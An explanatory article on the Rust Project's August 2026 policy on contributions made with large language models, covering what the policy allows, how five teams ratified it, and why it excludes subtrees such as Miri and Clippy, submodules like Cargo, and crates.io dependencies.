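# How Rust's LLM policy applies to submodules, subtrees and crates.io dependencies

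## Rust's main repository and its August 2026 LLM policy

Rust is a programming language for software that has to run fast without corrupting its own memory. Its main repository, rust-lang/rust, is public on GitHub and contains the compiler, which turns Rust source code into programs a computer can run; the standard library, which supplies the basic building blocks of Rust programs; and rustdoc, which generates documentation from source code. Every Rust program depends on code in this repository, which is why It's FOSS's *AI Can No Longer Rampage Through Rust's Code Repo* calls it very important to moderate. Anyone may propose a change by opening a pull request (PR), which maintainers review and then merge or close.

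In August 2026 five teams adopted the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, which sets out what contributors to the main repository may do with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Separate teams govern Rust's compiler, libraries, language design and other areas, and they decide by consensus, so the five teams had to agree on the policy. Jynn Nelson, who wrote the original text, explains in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) that Rust has no "benevolent dictator" who could ban LLM output outright or declare it a tool like any other. Some members find LLMs valuable, while others think the harm to society and the climate rules out any use. Nelson calls the result a policy "that everyone kinda dislikes", but still prefers it to having no written rules.

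The Rust Project's *Using external repositories* describes three ways that Rust includes code from outside its main repository. A subtree is a full copy of another project's files and history inside the main repository, which maintainers synchronise in both directions. Miri, a tool that detects certain dangerous errors in Rust programs, is a subtree. A submodule is a link from the main repository to one exact commit (a saved state) of another repository, such as that of Cargo, Rust's package manager. A crates.io dependency is a package, or crate, that the build downloads from Rust's public registry, crates.io. The August 2026 policy does not cover any of the three, and their maintainers may set their own rules.

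### Why the teams wanted written rules

A polished, well-tested PR used to be good evidence that its author had put in time and understood the code, and Rust's working habits developed around that. Reviewers were reluctant to close PRs, let a design change during review if new facts came up, and took a good PR as a sign that its author wanted to join the community and learn. Nelson's first reason for the policy is that polish is no longer good evidence of any of this. The author may not understand the code, and if an autonomous agent opened the PR, there may be nobody to mentor.

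Nelson's next reason is a shortage of reviewers. The main repository had 1,281 open PRs when the announcement appeared on 5 August 2026. More people have long wanted to write code for Rust than to review it, and LLMs increase the amount of code but not the number of reviewers. They also save reviewers less work than one might expect, since much of reviewing is deciding whether a change is a good idea at all. However, the 1,281 figure covers the whole backlog and doesn't show how much LLMs contributed to it. Nelson says only that there were "dozens" of LLM PRs before the policy.

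The last complaint is that some contributors paste a reviewer's question into an LLM and paste its answer back onto GitHub. Nelson says this wastes everyone's time, because a reviewer who wanted an LLM's opinion could have asked one directly, and breaches trust, because reviewers assume they are talking to a person.

Moderators were already handling such cases, but privately and inconsistently, and newcomers had their PRs closed under rules they couldn't read. Publishing the rules was meant to end that, and it also gave reviewers something to cite when they close a PR. All three of Nelson's reasons concern the people who write and review changes in the main repository. Defects in the finished compiler come up mainly in the conditions for LLM-created code.

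### What contributors may and may not do

Under the Rust Project's policy, the rules for using an LLM depend largely on whether anyone else has to read the output. Contributors may use an LLM freely, without telling anyone, as long as nobody else sees the result. For example, they may ask how part of the compiler works, summarise a long discussion, check a draft or build a personal tool. They may also ask for several possible fixes to a bug, learn from them and then write a fix from scratch. They may not repost a private summary in public.

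The policy also allows code that must be in a PR for technical reasons but is not meant for review, such as an experiment to measure the compiler's speed. Authors must mark these PRs as experimental. The policy strongly recommends disclosure at that stage, in case somebody else picks up the draft without knowing where it came from, and requires disclosure once the author removes the mark.

The bans mostly cover prose. Contributors may not post LLM-created comments, bug reports or PR descriptions from a personal account. They may quote LLM output if they clearly mark it and their own words are sufficient without it. They also may not submit LLM-created documentation, which includes safety comments (notes explaining why code that the compiler cannot check is safe) and diagnostics (the compiler's error messages and warnings). An LLM may help with the logic that decides when a message appears,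 under the conditions for LLM-created code, but a person must write the message.

The policy also bars teams from treating an LLM's review as enough to merge or reject a change, and from writing a process that only somebody with an LLM can carry out. Nelson's announcement describes the second ban as a matter of access, because nobody should need an LLM to contribute.

Between the free uses and the banned ones lie four that the policy allows if the contributor discloses them:

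- Machine translation, which the policy discourages because it can introduce misunderstandings. Contributors may always post the original message beside the translation, and Nelson says they need not write in English at all.
- Trivial changes, meaning those that a person could hardly write in any other way: a typo fix, a link, a synonym, a type signature that the language dictates.
- Bug-finding, if the person who reports the bug has personally verified it.
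- Review bots, meaning LLM accounts that comment on PRs. A maintainer must approve the bot once, its account must be separate and identifiable, and individual users must be able to block it. Its comments hold up a PR only if a human reviewer endorses them.

The teams know they cannot enforce many of these rules. Their stated aim is to remove plausible deniability, so that anyone who breaks a rule does so knowingly. Under the policy, reviewers do not have to look for LLM text and should not treat style as evidence of it, since people writing in a second language and neurodivergent people are among the most likely to be falsely accused. Dishonesty about LLM use is the only breach of the policy that counts as a violation of Rust's Code of Conduct, and it leads first to a warning and then to a possible ban for repeated offences. Reviewers and moderators handle all other breaches at their discretion.

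### The five conditions for LLM-created code

Code gets more room than prose, as an experiment that is supposed to inform later rules. A contributor may submit LLM-created code for review, with disclosure, if the change meets five conditions:

- Pre-arranged: a reviewer has agreed beforehand to review an LLM-created PR, and a new contributor must have spoken to the same person who will be assigned to it.
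- Non-critical: the change is extremely unlikely to damage soundness, the guarantee that safe Rust code cannot cause undefined behaviour such as memory corruption.
- High-quality: the code meets at least the standard that applies to any other change.
- Well-tested: the tests cover every edge case that the author or the reviewer can think of. If that part of the code has no test suite, the author must write one or close the PR.
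- Well-reviewed: author and reviewer both commit to understanding the code fully, and the author reviews it personally before posting it and after each change.

The testing standard is higher than for human-written code, on the grounds that LLMs make tests easier to write. Reviewers label these PRs "ai-assisted", and the policy halts further merges of them if they make up more than half of all PRs merged in a six-week window.

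The "non-critical" condition takes the most judgement. The policy's examples of non-critical code include internal tools, such as the program that checks documentation links. Its examples of critical code include the trait system, which determines what operations a type supports, and the construction of MIR, the compiler's intermediate form of a program. The Rust Project's *Reviewing with LLMs* advises reviewers that almost all of the compiler affects soundness, but that much of the main repository is not the compiler. For doubtful cases, it suggests keeping LLM-created code out of places "where wrong code does not look wrong". LLMs are good at producing plausible code, but in those places plausible code can easily be wrong.

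Members of the rust-lang organisation, the GitHub group to which Rust's maintainers belong, are exempt from this one condition, as are PRs that predate the policy. Members and their reviewers are trusted to judge for themselves, but the policy strongly discourages them from using the exemption. The policy requires only membership, but the advice for reviewers is to close a soundness-related PR unless its author is a member with experience in that area, and Nelson likewise refers to a "domain expert" in a summary. Nelson also says that the policy is the canonical text, so a member working in unfamiliar code is formally exempt, though a reviewer who follows the advice would close the PR.

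### Why editing does not change the category

The policy depends on the meaning of "LLM-created". The Rust Project's phrase is "originally created by an LLM", which it defines as text that an LLM generated, however much a person edited it afterwards. The Project argues that the first draft sets the style, which is then very hard to change. For comparison, it refers readers to the essay *What Colour are your bits?*, about how the law can treat two identical files differently because of where each came from.

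Whether text counts as LLM-created under the policy depends on how it was first produced. If someone generates a function with an LLM and then rewrites most of its lines, it is still LLM-created code. The policy does not count a new function that someone writes after reading the LLM's version and closing the window, even if the idea came from the LLM. This rule is simple to state and spares reviewers from arguing about how much editing is enough, but reviewers usually cannot see the origin in the code, so the rule depends on the author's honesty.

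The policy treats auto-completion in code editors like any other LLM output. In the official forum thread, *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* (2026), a contributor with repetitive strain injury in both wrists asked about completions that merely save keystrokes. One participant replied that most of these would count as trivial and so need disclosure, but called that requirement "probably overboard" and offered to consider relaxing it. The same participant thought speech-to-text needed no disclosure, although the policy does not mention it. Another noted that completion tools can also suggest whole blocks of code, sometimes "almost right yet subtly wrong", which makes a blanket exemption hard to defend.

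The most forceful objection in the thread came from a contributor with more than 100 PRs over more than a decade, who argued that the policy presumes LLM-assisted work to be inferior when reviewers should judge it on its merits. The contributor also resented having a request for review moved to a channel named "llm-mentoring". The objection is fair, because a rule based on how work was produced catches careful work along with careless work. Nelson had in effect already replied in the announcement that reviewers can no longer tell careful work from careless work by how a PR looks, and that finding out takes time they are short of. The exemption for members partly recognises established trust, but it applies only to the "non-critical" condition.

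### Changes since 5 August

The 5 August version of the policy has no disclosure section. It requires disclosure in several places, and under the heading "Be honest" it asks contributors to be truthful about the extent of their LLM use. By 30 August, the main repository contained *Agent instructions*, the Rust Project's file of rules for coding agents, with a link to a "disclosure requirements" section on the policy page. The policy may have been amended between those dates, or the link may be a mistake, since a web link to a missing heading still opens the page. The link alone is not enough to tell which happened, or what any new wording was.

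Nelson had promised a question about LLMs in the form that authors fill in when they open a PR. By 20 August, the Rust Project's PR template had two checkboxes, one for authors who did not use an LLM to create a change and one for those who did and have explained how. The agent instructions of 30 August require a disclosure to describe how much the LLM was used and for what, including whether it came up with an idea or helped to implement or review it. The author has to write the disclosure personally.

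The Rust Project's *Writing LLM-created code*, a guide for authors, asks for the same information and gives examples. It treats a bare "Generated with Claude Code" as a bad disclosure, because reviewers care less about which model an author used than about whether the idea was the author's own. In one of the good examples, the author wrote every commit by hand and used an LLM only to check the work before submitting it. That example goes further than the 5 August policy, which lets authors use an LLM this way without disclosing it. The PR template asks only about LLMs that created a change.

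The Rust Project's instructions for agents are also stricter on soundness than the policy. They require an agent to add or find a failing test and then stop before touching any soundness-sensitive code, with no exception for members. Under its own terms, the instructions file may tighten the limits on agents but may not create new duties for people.

Adding or removing a rule in the policy requires two approvals and no outstanding concerns from each team that ratified it. Typo fixes need only ordinary approval, and changes to the separate guidance for authors and reviewers have no special requirements. The teams can also dissolve the policy together, and Rust's leadership council can end it if there is evidence of active harm to the project.

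The August 2026 policy also provides that if a project-wide LLM policy committee is formed, any policy it sets will take precedence. The Rust Project's *Program management update* (2026), published in July, reported a proposal, then still under discussion, for such a committee. The council would delegate the power to write and edit LLM policy for all of Rust to four or five people with differing views on LLMs.

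## Which repositories and teams the policy covers, and why it stops there

The August 2026 policy applies to a contribution only if someone makes it in the main repository and it falls to a team that ratified the policy. The Rust Project's scope clause names five such teams, together with their subteams: compiler; libs, which maintains the standard library; types, which looks after the type system; rustdoc; and bootstrap, which maintains the system that builds the compiler. The clause leaves out:

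- other repositories in the rust-lang organisation
- outside code that enters as a subtree, a submodule or a crates.io dependency
- any team that did not adopt the policy, such as lang, which decides the design of the language, and edition, which manages the optional sets of language changes that Rust brings out every few years.

These exclusions overlap. Cargo is excluded both because it has its own repository under rust-lang and because it enters the main repository as a submodule. Subtrees need a separate mention because their files are in the main repository, so a rule based only on location would have covered them.

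### How the clause applies to particular contributions

When someone opens a PR in the main repository to fix the compiler, the whole policy applies and the compiler team is responsible for the code. If someone submits a patch to Cargo's repository, none of the policy applies and Cargo's maintainers decide what to accept.

The boundary is harder to draw for material that is in the main repository but belongs to the lang team. The policy does not cover stabilisation reports, which argue for turning an experimental language feature on for everyone, so it does not stop anyone from having an LLM write one. But the code that turns the feature on is compiler code and has to meet the policy's conditions. The policy also does not cover the lang team's proposals and tracking issues, the language documentation or the style guide.

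The policy can exempt one part of a PR and cover the rest. A lint is a check that warns about code that is legal but probably a mistake. Each lint has a name, such as "unused_variables", that programmers use to turn the warning on or off. The policy exempts the names of compiler lints but not their messages. If a contributor adds a new lint, an LLM may choose the name, but a person has to write the message, and the logic that decides when the warning appears is subject to the conditions for LLM-created code.

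Direct quotations from exempt texts are also exempt, even in documentation and diagnostics. A contributor can't paste an LLM-created explanation into the standard library's documentation, but could quote the same words from the language documentation if they already appeared there. The exemption lets LLM-created text into documentation despite the ban, but it is sensible because contributors would otherwise have to investigate the origin of every sentence they quote.

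The owners of excluded code may set their own policies but don't have to, and the August policy does not apply by default if they have none. Rust's Code of Conduct applies everywhere in the project, but the rule that treats dishonesty about LLM use as a breach of it is part of the August policy, so someone who hides LLM use in an excluded repository does not break that rule. In the announcement, Nelson acknowledged this gap by listing "repositories without an explicit policy" among the areas a project-wide policy should cover, along with chats, forums and public communications.

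### Why the scope is so narrow

On 17 April 2026, Nelson (jyn514 on GitHub) opened the PR that became the policy. The scope was narrow from the start, and *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust* (jyn514, 2026) gives several reasons.

The most practical reason for the limited scope is that an attempt at a wider rule had already failed. Project members had tried for more than a month to agree on a policy for all of Rust, without much progress, and had posted more than 3,000 messages about it on Zulip, the project's chat platform. The PR describes the narrower policy as "cutting our losses", so that moderators would have something better than ad hoc decisions. Nelson did not think members would agree on a complete ban either, and expected that even trying for one would cause many people to leave.

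The narrow scope also reduced the number of possible objections. The PR asked anyone with a concern to name the specific parts of their work in the main repository that the policy would disrupt, and then to consider whether the disruption was worth blocking the policy over, so a maintainer who worked only on Cargo had nothing to object to on those terms.

Another reason was urgency. The main repository was receiving what jyn514 calls a "deluge" of low-effort PRs, written mostly by LLMs, and the subtrees did not have the same moderation problem. The PR gives no figures for either claim. This reason concerns moderators' workload in April 2026, not the quality of a subtree's code or where that code ends up. It would no longer hold if the low-effort PRs moved to Miri or Clippy.

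Finally, teams may need different rules because their code does different jobs. Nelson's example is Clippy, a collection of several hundred additional lints, where the standard for correctness is much lower than in the compiler. That seems right, because a mistake in the compiler can make a correct program misbehave, while a mistake in Clippy usually produces a bad suggestion, which a programmer can ignore. This difference is a good argument for letting Clippy have its own rule, as it now does. The argument is much weaker for leaving out LLVM, the separate project that the compiler uses to produce machine code, since a mistake there can be as harmful as one in the compiler. A better explanation for leaving out LLVM is that Rust's teams do not run the project and cannot set its rules.

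According to the PR, with one policy for all of Rust, everyone would know the rules everywhere, and it would be easy to bring more code into the main repository later. Under separate policies, contributors have to check each repository's rules, and a subproject that had accepted LLM-created code under looser rules would bring that code with it if it moved into the main repository. The policy counts code as LLM-created however much a person has changed it, so the teams would have to make an exception for the imported code or ask somebody to write it again.

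### The two project-wide proposals

Two proposals for a project-wide policy were open while the teams discussed Nelson's. Both were RFCs (requests for comments), the documents in which Rust contributors propose major changes.

RFC 3950 dates from 17 April, the same day as Nelson's PR. It would have set minimum rules for all Rust Project spaces, covering comments and issues as well as code. Contributors could have submitted AI-generated work only if they had taken a real part in creating it, had checked it carefully, had good reason to believe they understood it, and could explain it to a reviewer. The RFC would also have barred them from passing a reviewer's questions to an AI tool and posting the answers. It did not require disclosure, and it allowed teams to adopt more specific rules.

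Critics of RFC 3950 said that its rules were almost impossible to enforce, because a reviewer cannot reliably tell whether an author has taken care. The longest argument was about disclosure. The RFC's author worried that requiring disclosure would erode trust within the project, and cited research in which people who admitted to using AI were trusted less even when their work was equally good. One reply was that readers react even worse when they notice undisclosed LLM use, because they then also suspect dishonesty. Another was that a security-sensitive project ought to know how its code was produced. The five teams' policy requires disclosure, as the critics wanted.

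On 4 May, a contributor with the username clarfonthey opened the second proposal, RFC 3959. In its original form, *Project-wide LLM policy* (clarfonthey, 2026) called its approach "honesty over purity". It would have required contributors to every repository in the rust-lang organisation to disclose any nontrivial use of an LLM in as much detail as possible. Reviewers could have rejected work that its author did not fully understand, and repeated lying about LLM use would have breached the Code of Conduct. Each team could have decided how much nontrivial use to accept, with extra limits in spaces that several teams share.

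This version was compatible with Nelson's policy. clarfonthey wrote that the RFC would not replace the main repository's rules, which could take effect first, and that the project could resolve any inconsistencies after accepting an RFC.

The policy drew objections from both sides. One commenter, lumi-me-not, wanted to ban all nontrivial use, arguing that disclosing something unethical does not make it acceptable, and thought that individual repositories should be able to tighten the project's rule but never loosen it. Another, Diggsey, thought the policy should not consider ethics at all. Diggsey called the rules themselves "a good compromise" but complained that much of the remaining text read like an essay on the author's personal beliefs, which would make consensus harder. Replying to lumi-me-not, clarfonthey agreed with the ethical objection but said that a low bar was the most likely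 to be accepted.

The RFC did not stay there. A later revision forbids nontrivial use throughout the project and drops the general provision for teams to set their own rules. The two versions would have had very different effects on subprojects:

| | RFC 3950 | RFC 3959, first version | RFC 3959, later revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-created code | Allowed if the contributor took part, checked it, understands it and can explain it | Allowed with disclosure, if the team accepts it | Banned, except for trivial uses |
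| Disclosure | Not required | Required for nontrivial use | Required for any use that might be nontrivial |
| Freedom of each team | May add more specific rules | May set its own rules on nontrivial use | May judge what counts as trivial |

Cargo, Clippy and Miri would have kept most of their freedom under the versions in the first two columns, and gained some shared minimum rules. The revised RFC 3959 would have taken most of that freedom away. None of the three versions would have covered everything that goes into a Rust release, because a Rust Project rule does not bind LLVM's developers or the many crates.io package authors who work outside the Project.

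Both RFCs were still open in May. Neither had been adopted by 5 August, when Nelson wrote that Rust would still benefit from a project-wide policy. In the official forum thread, *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a supporter called the new rules a good temporary solution until the project could agree on something wider. It is unclear whether either RFC has progressed since then.

### How the teams ratified the policy

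The teams decided by final comment period (FCP), Rust's usual procedure for decisions that need broad agreement. Each voting member ticks a box to approve, and a member with a serious objection can register a concern, which blocks the decision until somebody resolves it. Once enough members have approved and no concerns remain, a final ten-day comment period begins.

jyn514 first tagged four teams on the PR: libs, compiler, rustdoc and bootstrap. The types team joined later. The early reviews were favourable. One reviewer, davidtwco, was happy with the text as an initial policy, and another, jieyouxu, liked its short list of concrete examples but held back formal approval until there was wider agreement. The discussion grew more hostile, and on 23 May the project locked it as "too heated". Nelson unlocked it the next day, after the end of RustWeek, a conference that many of the members had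 been busy with.

The joint vote confused many people following it, so clarfonthey posted a count in the thread on 24 May. The count assumed, as others had recommended, that each team needed approval from all but two of its voting members. All nine rustdoc members had approved. The compiler team had exactly enough approvals, with 11 of 13 members, as did the types team, with three of five. Only two of the five libs members had approved, one short of the threshold. The count did not include bootstrap.

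The four lists have 32 entries but only 30 people, because two members vote in both the compiler and types teams. This fits Nelson's later complaint about "nightmare" 30-person approvals. A project-wide rule would have needed the agreement of many more teams, which is why the original talks on one were so difficult.

At least one concern was still outstanding, so one more approval from libs would not have settled the matter. The libs member joshtriplett wrote in the thread that there were two, one from before the lock and one that the lock had prevented anyone from filing. He was discussing both with Nelson and two other members and promised not to "let the block sit there". On 10 June jyn514 reported that they thought they had a way forward but writing it up would take until the following week. The PR merged, and the announcement followed on 5 August, almost four months after Nelson had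 opened the PR.

### Whether a team can withdraw

On 11 June, with the concerns still open, compiler team member tmandry objected to the rules for changing the policy in the thread on jyn514's PR. Under those rules, a single unresolved concern in any ratifying team blocks a major change. tmandry argued that this would make the policy very hard to change. The compiler team is large and LLMs are controversial, so somebody would almost certainly object, and even one team would struggle to approve a change. Requiring every ratifying team to approve it would build in "a bias for inaction". tmandry wanted each team to use its own lightweight process for policy decisions where it had one.

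tmandry also pointed out that the draft did not say whether a team could withdraw without the consent of the others. The answer, tmandry thought, was "certainly yes", and the policy ought to say so.

clarfonthey replied that the teams could not really act separately while they shared a repository. Changes to the compiler have large effects on the standard library and the other way round, and some PRs change both, so the two teams' standards for review and merging cannot drift far apart. The one possible exception was rustdoc, which could move out of the main repository and come back as a subtree. As for the bias towards inaction, clarfonthey said that the libs team was planning to let an FCP override concerns about proposed changes to the library's interface. Uncontroversial changes would stay quick, and disputed ones would go to a full vote.

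tmandry was asking what a team has the right to do, while clarfonthey was describing what would work in practice, so they were partly answering different questions. The published policy still doesn't state whether a team has the right to withdraw, and its scope clause can reasonably be read either way. The clause limits the policy to teams that have ratified it, which suggests that the policy depends on consent and that a team could withdraw its consent. But the clause also lists the five teams by name, and removing one looks like a major change, which would need all five teams' approval.

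If the rustdoc team moved its tool to a subtree, the policy would immediately stop covering it. Nobody was proposing this, and every rustdoc member had just voted for the policy. But after such a move, the team could accept LLM-created documentation or stop asking for disclosure, even if the same people maintained the same tool and Rust releases still included it. The policy's scope therefore depends partly on how Rust's teams organise their repositories, which they can change for reasons unrelated to LLMs.

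### What could override the split

The published policy kept the amendment rule that tmandry had criticised. The rule requires two approvals per team, far fewer than the 11 out of 13 in the original vote, and Nelson says that the policy is easier to change than it was to adopt. But one determined objector in any of the five teams can still block a change. If the amendment process proves unworkable, especially if it seriously hinders a team's decisions about its own area, the policy allows Rust's leadership council to change the process through its own FCP. This partly meets tmandry's objection, although the decision rests with the council.

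The ratifying teams can use these procedures to rewrite the rules for the main repository, but probably not to extend them to Cargo or Clippy. The Rust Project's *Leadership Council* page describes top-level teams as the ultimate decision-makers in their own areas, and the August policy binds only teams that have agreed to it, so Cargo's maintainers would have to agree to it too. Either the ratifying teams or the council can dissolve the policy, but that would only put the main repository in the same position as a repository that has never written any rules, and the subprojects would still have no common rule.

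A project-wide LLM committee, proposed by a project member called oli, could go further. According to the Rust Project's July update, its members would need to have the trust of both the council and the wider project, and be able to make progress despite disagreeing. The proposal also aims for everyone in the project to feel comfortable approaching at least one member. A small standing group could respond to changes in the AI industry without another vote of 30 people.

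Creating the committee would not by itself change anything in the main repository, since only a policy that the committee sets takes precedence. The August policy doesn't cover Clippy, Miri or Cargo, so what happened to their rules would depend on the powers that the council delegated to the committee. A committee with authority over the whole project could replace the subprojects' rules, set a minimum for them to build on, or leave them alone and deal only with repositories that have no rules. Like the two RFCs, it could not bind LLVM or independent package authors.

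The committee did not exist when the policy came out. The council makes its decisions by FCP on public issues. Its list of recent decisions in *Leadership Council update* (Huss, 2026), published on 6 July, includes a new funding team and a new team to document how the project works, but no LLM committee. The Rust Project's update of 14 July described the proposal as under "open, active discussion", and on 5 August Nelson said the council was still considering it. It is not established whether the council has created the committee since then.

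## Subtrees: code copied in both directions

Rust's main repository includes ten pieces of software as subtrees. Each has its own repository, where its maintainers do most of their work, and a full copy in the main repository that compiler contributors can also edit. The August 2026 policy excludes all ten. The exclusion is easy to apply to a patch sent to Clippy's own repository, for example, but harder to apply to changes made in the main repository's copy. Rust keeps the copies largely to allow such changes.

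### Why Rust uses copies

Beránek and Jung explain in *How Josh helps Rust manage code across multiple repositories* (2026) that the main repository is large enough to scare new contributors, its automated tests are slow, and its procedures mostly suit the compiler team. A tool with its own repository gets faster tests, and its team can handle bug reports and reviews in its own way. The team can also let a new maintainer merge changes to that tool alone, rather than to "all of Rust".

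The main repository still needs these tools' code because it builds the versions that programmers download. Some also depend on the compiler's internal interfaces, which can change at any time, and somebody has to repair the tools when that happens.

A submodule makes such repairs awkward because it is only a link to another repository. Someone first has to merge the compiler change, which breaks the tool. They then fix the tool in its own repository and open another PR in the main repository to move the link to the fixed version. Until that PR is merged, the tool may not work in nightly releases, the daily test versions of Rust. Rust used to manage Clippy and Miri this way, and Beránek and Jung call the experience "extremely poor" for both users and developers.

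With a subtree, a single PR can change the compiler and fix the tool. The disadvantage is that there are two copies of the tool, and people change both.

### How the copies stay in step

Suppose Miri's maintainers merge ten changes in their own repository while compiler contributors make two edits to the copy in the main repository. An outbound sync is a PR that applies those two edits to Miri's repository. Once Miri's maintainers merge it, their repository has all twelve changes. An inbound sync is a PR that then brings the ten changes into the main repository. The two copies then match until somebody edits one of them.

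Maintainers normally do the outbound sync first, so that they can resolve any conflicts between the two sets of changes in the subproject's own repository. They resolve conflicts by hand, and the Rust Project's *rustfmt subtree sync procedure* warns that it is easy to do so incorrectly. Before merging an outbound sync, rustfmt's maintainers also run a check for unexpected changes in how the tool formats code and resolve any failures.

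Each subproject syncs on its own schedule. The Rust Project's *Syncing changes between Clippy and rust-lang/rust* sets out a two-way sync every two weeks. For stdarch, which is part of the standard library, the Rust Project's *Add CI workflow for automatically performing subtree sync pulls* describes a bot that attempts an outbound sync every Monday and Thursday. If there are changes to copy, the bot opens or updates a PR. It alerts the maintainers if the sync fails or a PR has been open for more than a week. The maintainers carry out inbound syncs themselves.

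Inbound syncs can be large. The one in the Rust Project's *Clippy subtree update* changed 235 files, adding 4,509 lines and removing 2,774.

### git subtree and Josh

Rust originally synced all its subtrees with git subtree, a command in the version-control system Git. The official version is too slow for a repository the size of Rust's. A patch that Git's developers never merged made it fast enough for Clippy, but syncing Miri still did not finish after many hours. git subtree also duplicated some commits and interfered with the command that shows who last changed each line.

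Its replacement, Josh (Just One Single History), is roughly ten times as fast. The Rust Project's *Infrastructure Team 2025 Q3 Recap and Q4 Plan* (2025) announced rustc-josh-sync, a program that gives maintainers the same few commands for every Josh subtree. In June 2026, Miri, rust-analyzer, stdarch, compiler-builtins and the compiler development guide used Josh, and the other five subtrees still used git subtree. The Rust Project's current instructions describe all ten as Josh subtrees.

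The two tools use "push" and "pull" for opposite sync directions. A push sends changes out of the repository where the maintainer is working. Maintainers run git subtree from the main repository, so its push is an outbound sync. They run rustc-josh-sync from the subproject's repository, so its push is an inbound sync.

They also record history differently. git subtree copies a subproject's commits unchanged, so a commit that began in Clippy's repository contains only Clippy's files. Josh rewrites each commit to look as if its author had made the change inside the main repository. According to *How to migrate from git subtree to josh-proxy*, you can't tell from the main repository's history which changes people made there and which they made in the subproject. This matters for LLM rules because the place where somebody proposed a change largely determines which rules applied to it. To find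 out which rules applied, you would have to trace the commit to the PR where it was first reviewed.

### The ten subtrees

The Rust Project's list of subtrees includes much more than developer tools:

| Group | Subtree | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Clippy | Warns about probable mistakes in legal code |
| Tools | Miri | Runs a program and detects undefined behaviour |
| Tools | rustfmt | Lays out source code in a standard style |
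| Tools | rust-analyzer | Gives code editors completion, navigation and error checking |
| Standard library | stdarch | Gives programs access to the special instructions of particular processors |
| Standard library | compiler-builtins | Supplies basic routines for compiled programs, such as arithmetic that a processor can't do directly |
| Standard library | portable-simd | Lets the same code process several values at once on different processors |
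| Code generators | Cranelift | Aims to shorten compilation while a programmer is testing and debugging |
| Code generators | GCC | Uses the GCC compiler's machinery to support more kinds of processor |
| Documentation | Compiler development guide | Explains how the compiler works and how to contribute to it |

The Rust Project's instructions for external repositories also give an outdated example of a submodule, stdarch, which is now a subtree. Beránek and Jung list it among the subtrees that use Josh, and it wouldn't need a bot to sync it if it were only a link. The error doesn't affect the August policy, which excludes both subtrees and submodules, but it could mislead a contributor about where to send a patch, since people may edit a subtree in the main repository but not a submodule.

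A project can also move from one category to another. compiler-builtins was a crates.io dependency before it became a subtree. The Rust Project's *Merge compiler-builtins as a Josh subtree* explains that changing an experimental language feature sometimes required new code in compiler-builtins too, and the update could get stuck because each change had to wait for the other. Maintainers can now make both changes at once.

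A directory's location doesn't show who maintains it. The copy of compiler-builtins is in the standard library's directory, and the GCC code generator is in the compiler's directory, next to code that the compiler team maintains. A contributor could easily edit either without realising that it is a subtree.

### When a compiler change breaks Miri

Miri runs on an interpreter inside the compiler, which the compiler also uses to calculate constants during compilation. Suppose a contributor adds an argument to one of the interpreter's functions. Miri calls that function in a dozen places, so it no longer builds. According to the Rust Project's development guide, the contributor should fix Miri in the same PR, which then contains both compiler code and Miri code.

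The August policy clearly covers the compiler code. The interpreter affects soundness, so an LLM-created change to it would probably fail the "non-critical" condition. Only a member of the rust-lang organisation could submit such a change. Contributors also have to write the PR description themselves, because it publicly describes a compiler change in the main repository.

The Rust Project's scope clause is best read as exempting the repairs to Miri from the policy, because it excludes subtrees as well as the subprojects' own repositories. jyn514's original proposal also described the exclusion as covering "subtrees of rust-lang/rust". On this reading, contributors could use an LLM to write the repairs without meeting the five conditions for LLM-created code.

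But several of the policy's rules apply to whole PRs. An LLM-created PR carries the "ai-assisted" label, counts towards the limit of half of all merged PRs and needs a reviewer who has agreed in advance. It's unclear from the policy whether a PR is LLM-created if an LLM wrote only the part that belongs to Miri. The box for LLM use in the main repository's PR template also applies to the whole PR, so an honest author would have to tick it whichever part the LLM wrote.

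It is also unclear whether Miri's own AI rule applies to these repairs. The policy lets subtrees set their own rules but doesn't make those rules binding in the main repository. Miri's rule would cover the repairs if it applies to every contribution to the software. If it applies only to PRs in Miri's repository, there may be no written AI rule for the repairs.

The answer matters little in this example. There is only one sensible way to add the same argument in a dozen places, so the repairs would probably count as trivial, and even the August policy would allow an LLM to make them with disclosure. The answer matters more if the repair takes judgement. For instance, if the compiler stops recording information that Miri relies on to detect a kind of error, somebody has to find another way to detect it. An LLM might produce a repair that builds and passes the tests but makes Miri miss some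 of those errors.

Anyone unsure whether the policy covers something is asked to talk to the moderation team. A contributor in this position can avoid most of the difficulty by disclosing LLM use in either part and asking a Miri maintainer to look at the repairs.

### Who reviews changes to the copies

A bot notifies a subproject's maintainers when a PR in the main repository changes their files. In February 2026, for example, the Rust Project's bot tagged a maintainer of the GCC code generator on a PR that changed the generator's directory. A notification doesn't guarantee that the maintainer will review the change.

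This went wrong in 2022 with a PR that added a new compiler interface for Clippy and Miri to share. The PR had to change both tools, because otherwise nothing would have used the interface and nobody could have known whether it worked. It merged without a review from the Clippy team. In the discussion that followed, jyn514 promised in *Document the policy for subtree changes* (2022) to give Clippy's maintainers a chance to review similar PRs. The Clippy maintainer flip1995 said that notifications had worked well when there was time to look at every PR, but that there no longer was.

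In the same discussion, the Clippy and rustfmt teams wanted people to make functional changes in those projects' own repositories unless there was a compelling reason not to. The Miri team preferred this too, but Ralf Jung, one of its maintainers, pointed out that changes to the interpreter often involve both repositories and can then be made only in the main one. Jung had never seen anyone send a change there that affected only Miri.

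People have still made such changes to rustfmt. Its commit history includes a February 2024 PR that added formatting for a new piece of syntax. The PR's author opened it in the main repository because it would otherwise have had to wait for a full sync. They asked rustfmt's maintainers for a review, and one of them approved it.

The same month, a compiler change altered how error messages reach the user. rustfmt skips the part of the compiler that now handled this, so it could crash. A separate commit added a fix, and a later one moved it because it missed some cases. The development guide's request to repair a subtree in the same PR therefore works best when the tool stops building. If the tool builds but misbehaves, the repair may come later, in a PR that changes only the subtree's files. The August policy would exclude that PR more clearly than the mixed one in the Miri example, even though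 both would repair damage from a compiler change.

### What happens to the repair afterwards

Once the PR merges, the next outbound sync carries the repairs to Miri's repository, along with any other edits to the copy since the last sync. It doesn't include the compiler code or the author's disclosure, which is in the description of the original PR.

If an LLM wrote the repairs and Miri's rules would not have allowed this, Miri's maintainers could refuse the sync. But the repairs would already be in the main repository, and Miri would need some version of them to work with the new compiler, so the maintainers would have to write a replacement and send it back in the next inbound sync. Objecting before the original PR merged would be much easier, but one of them would have to see the notification and read the PR in time.

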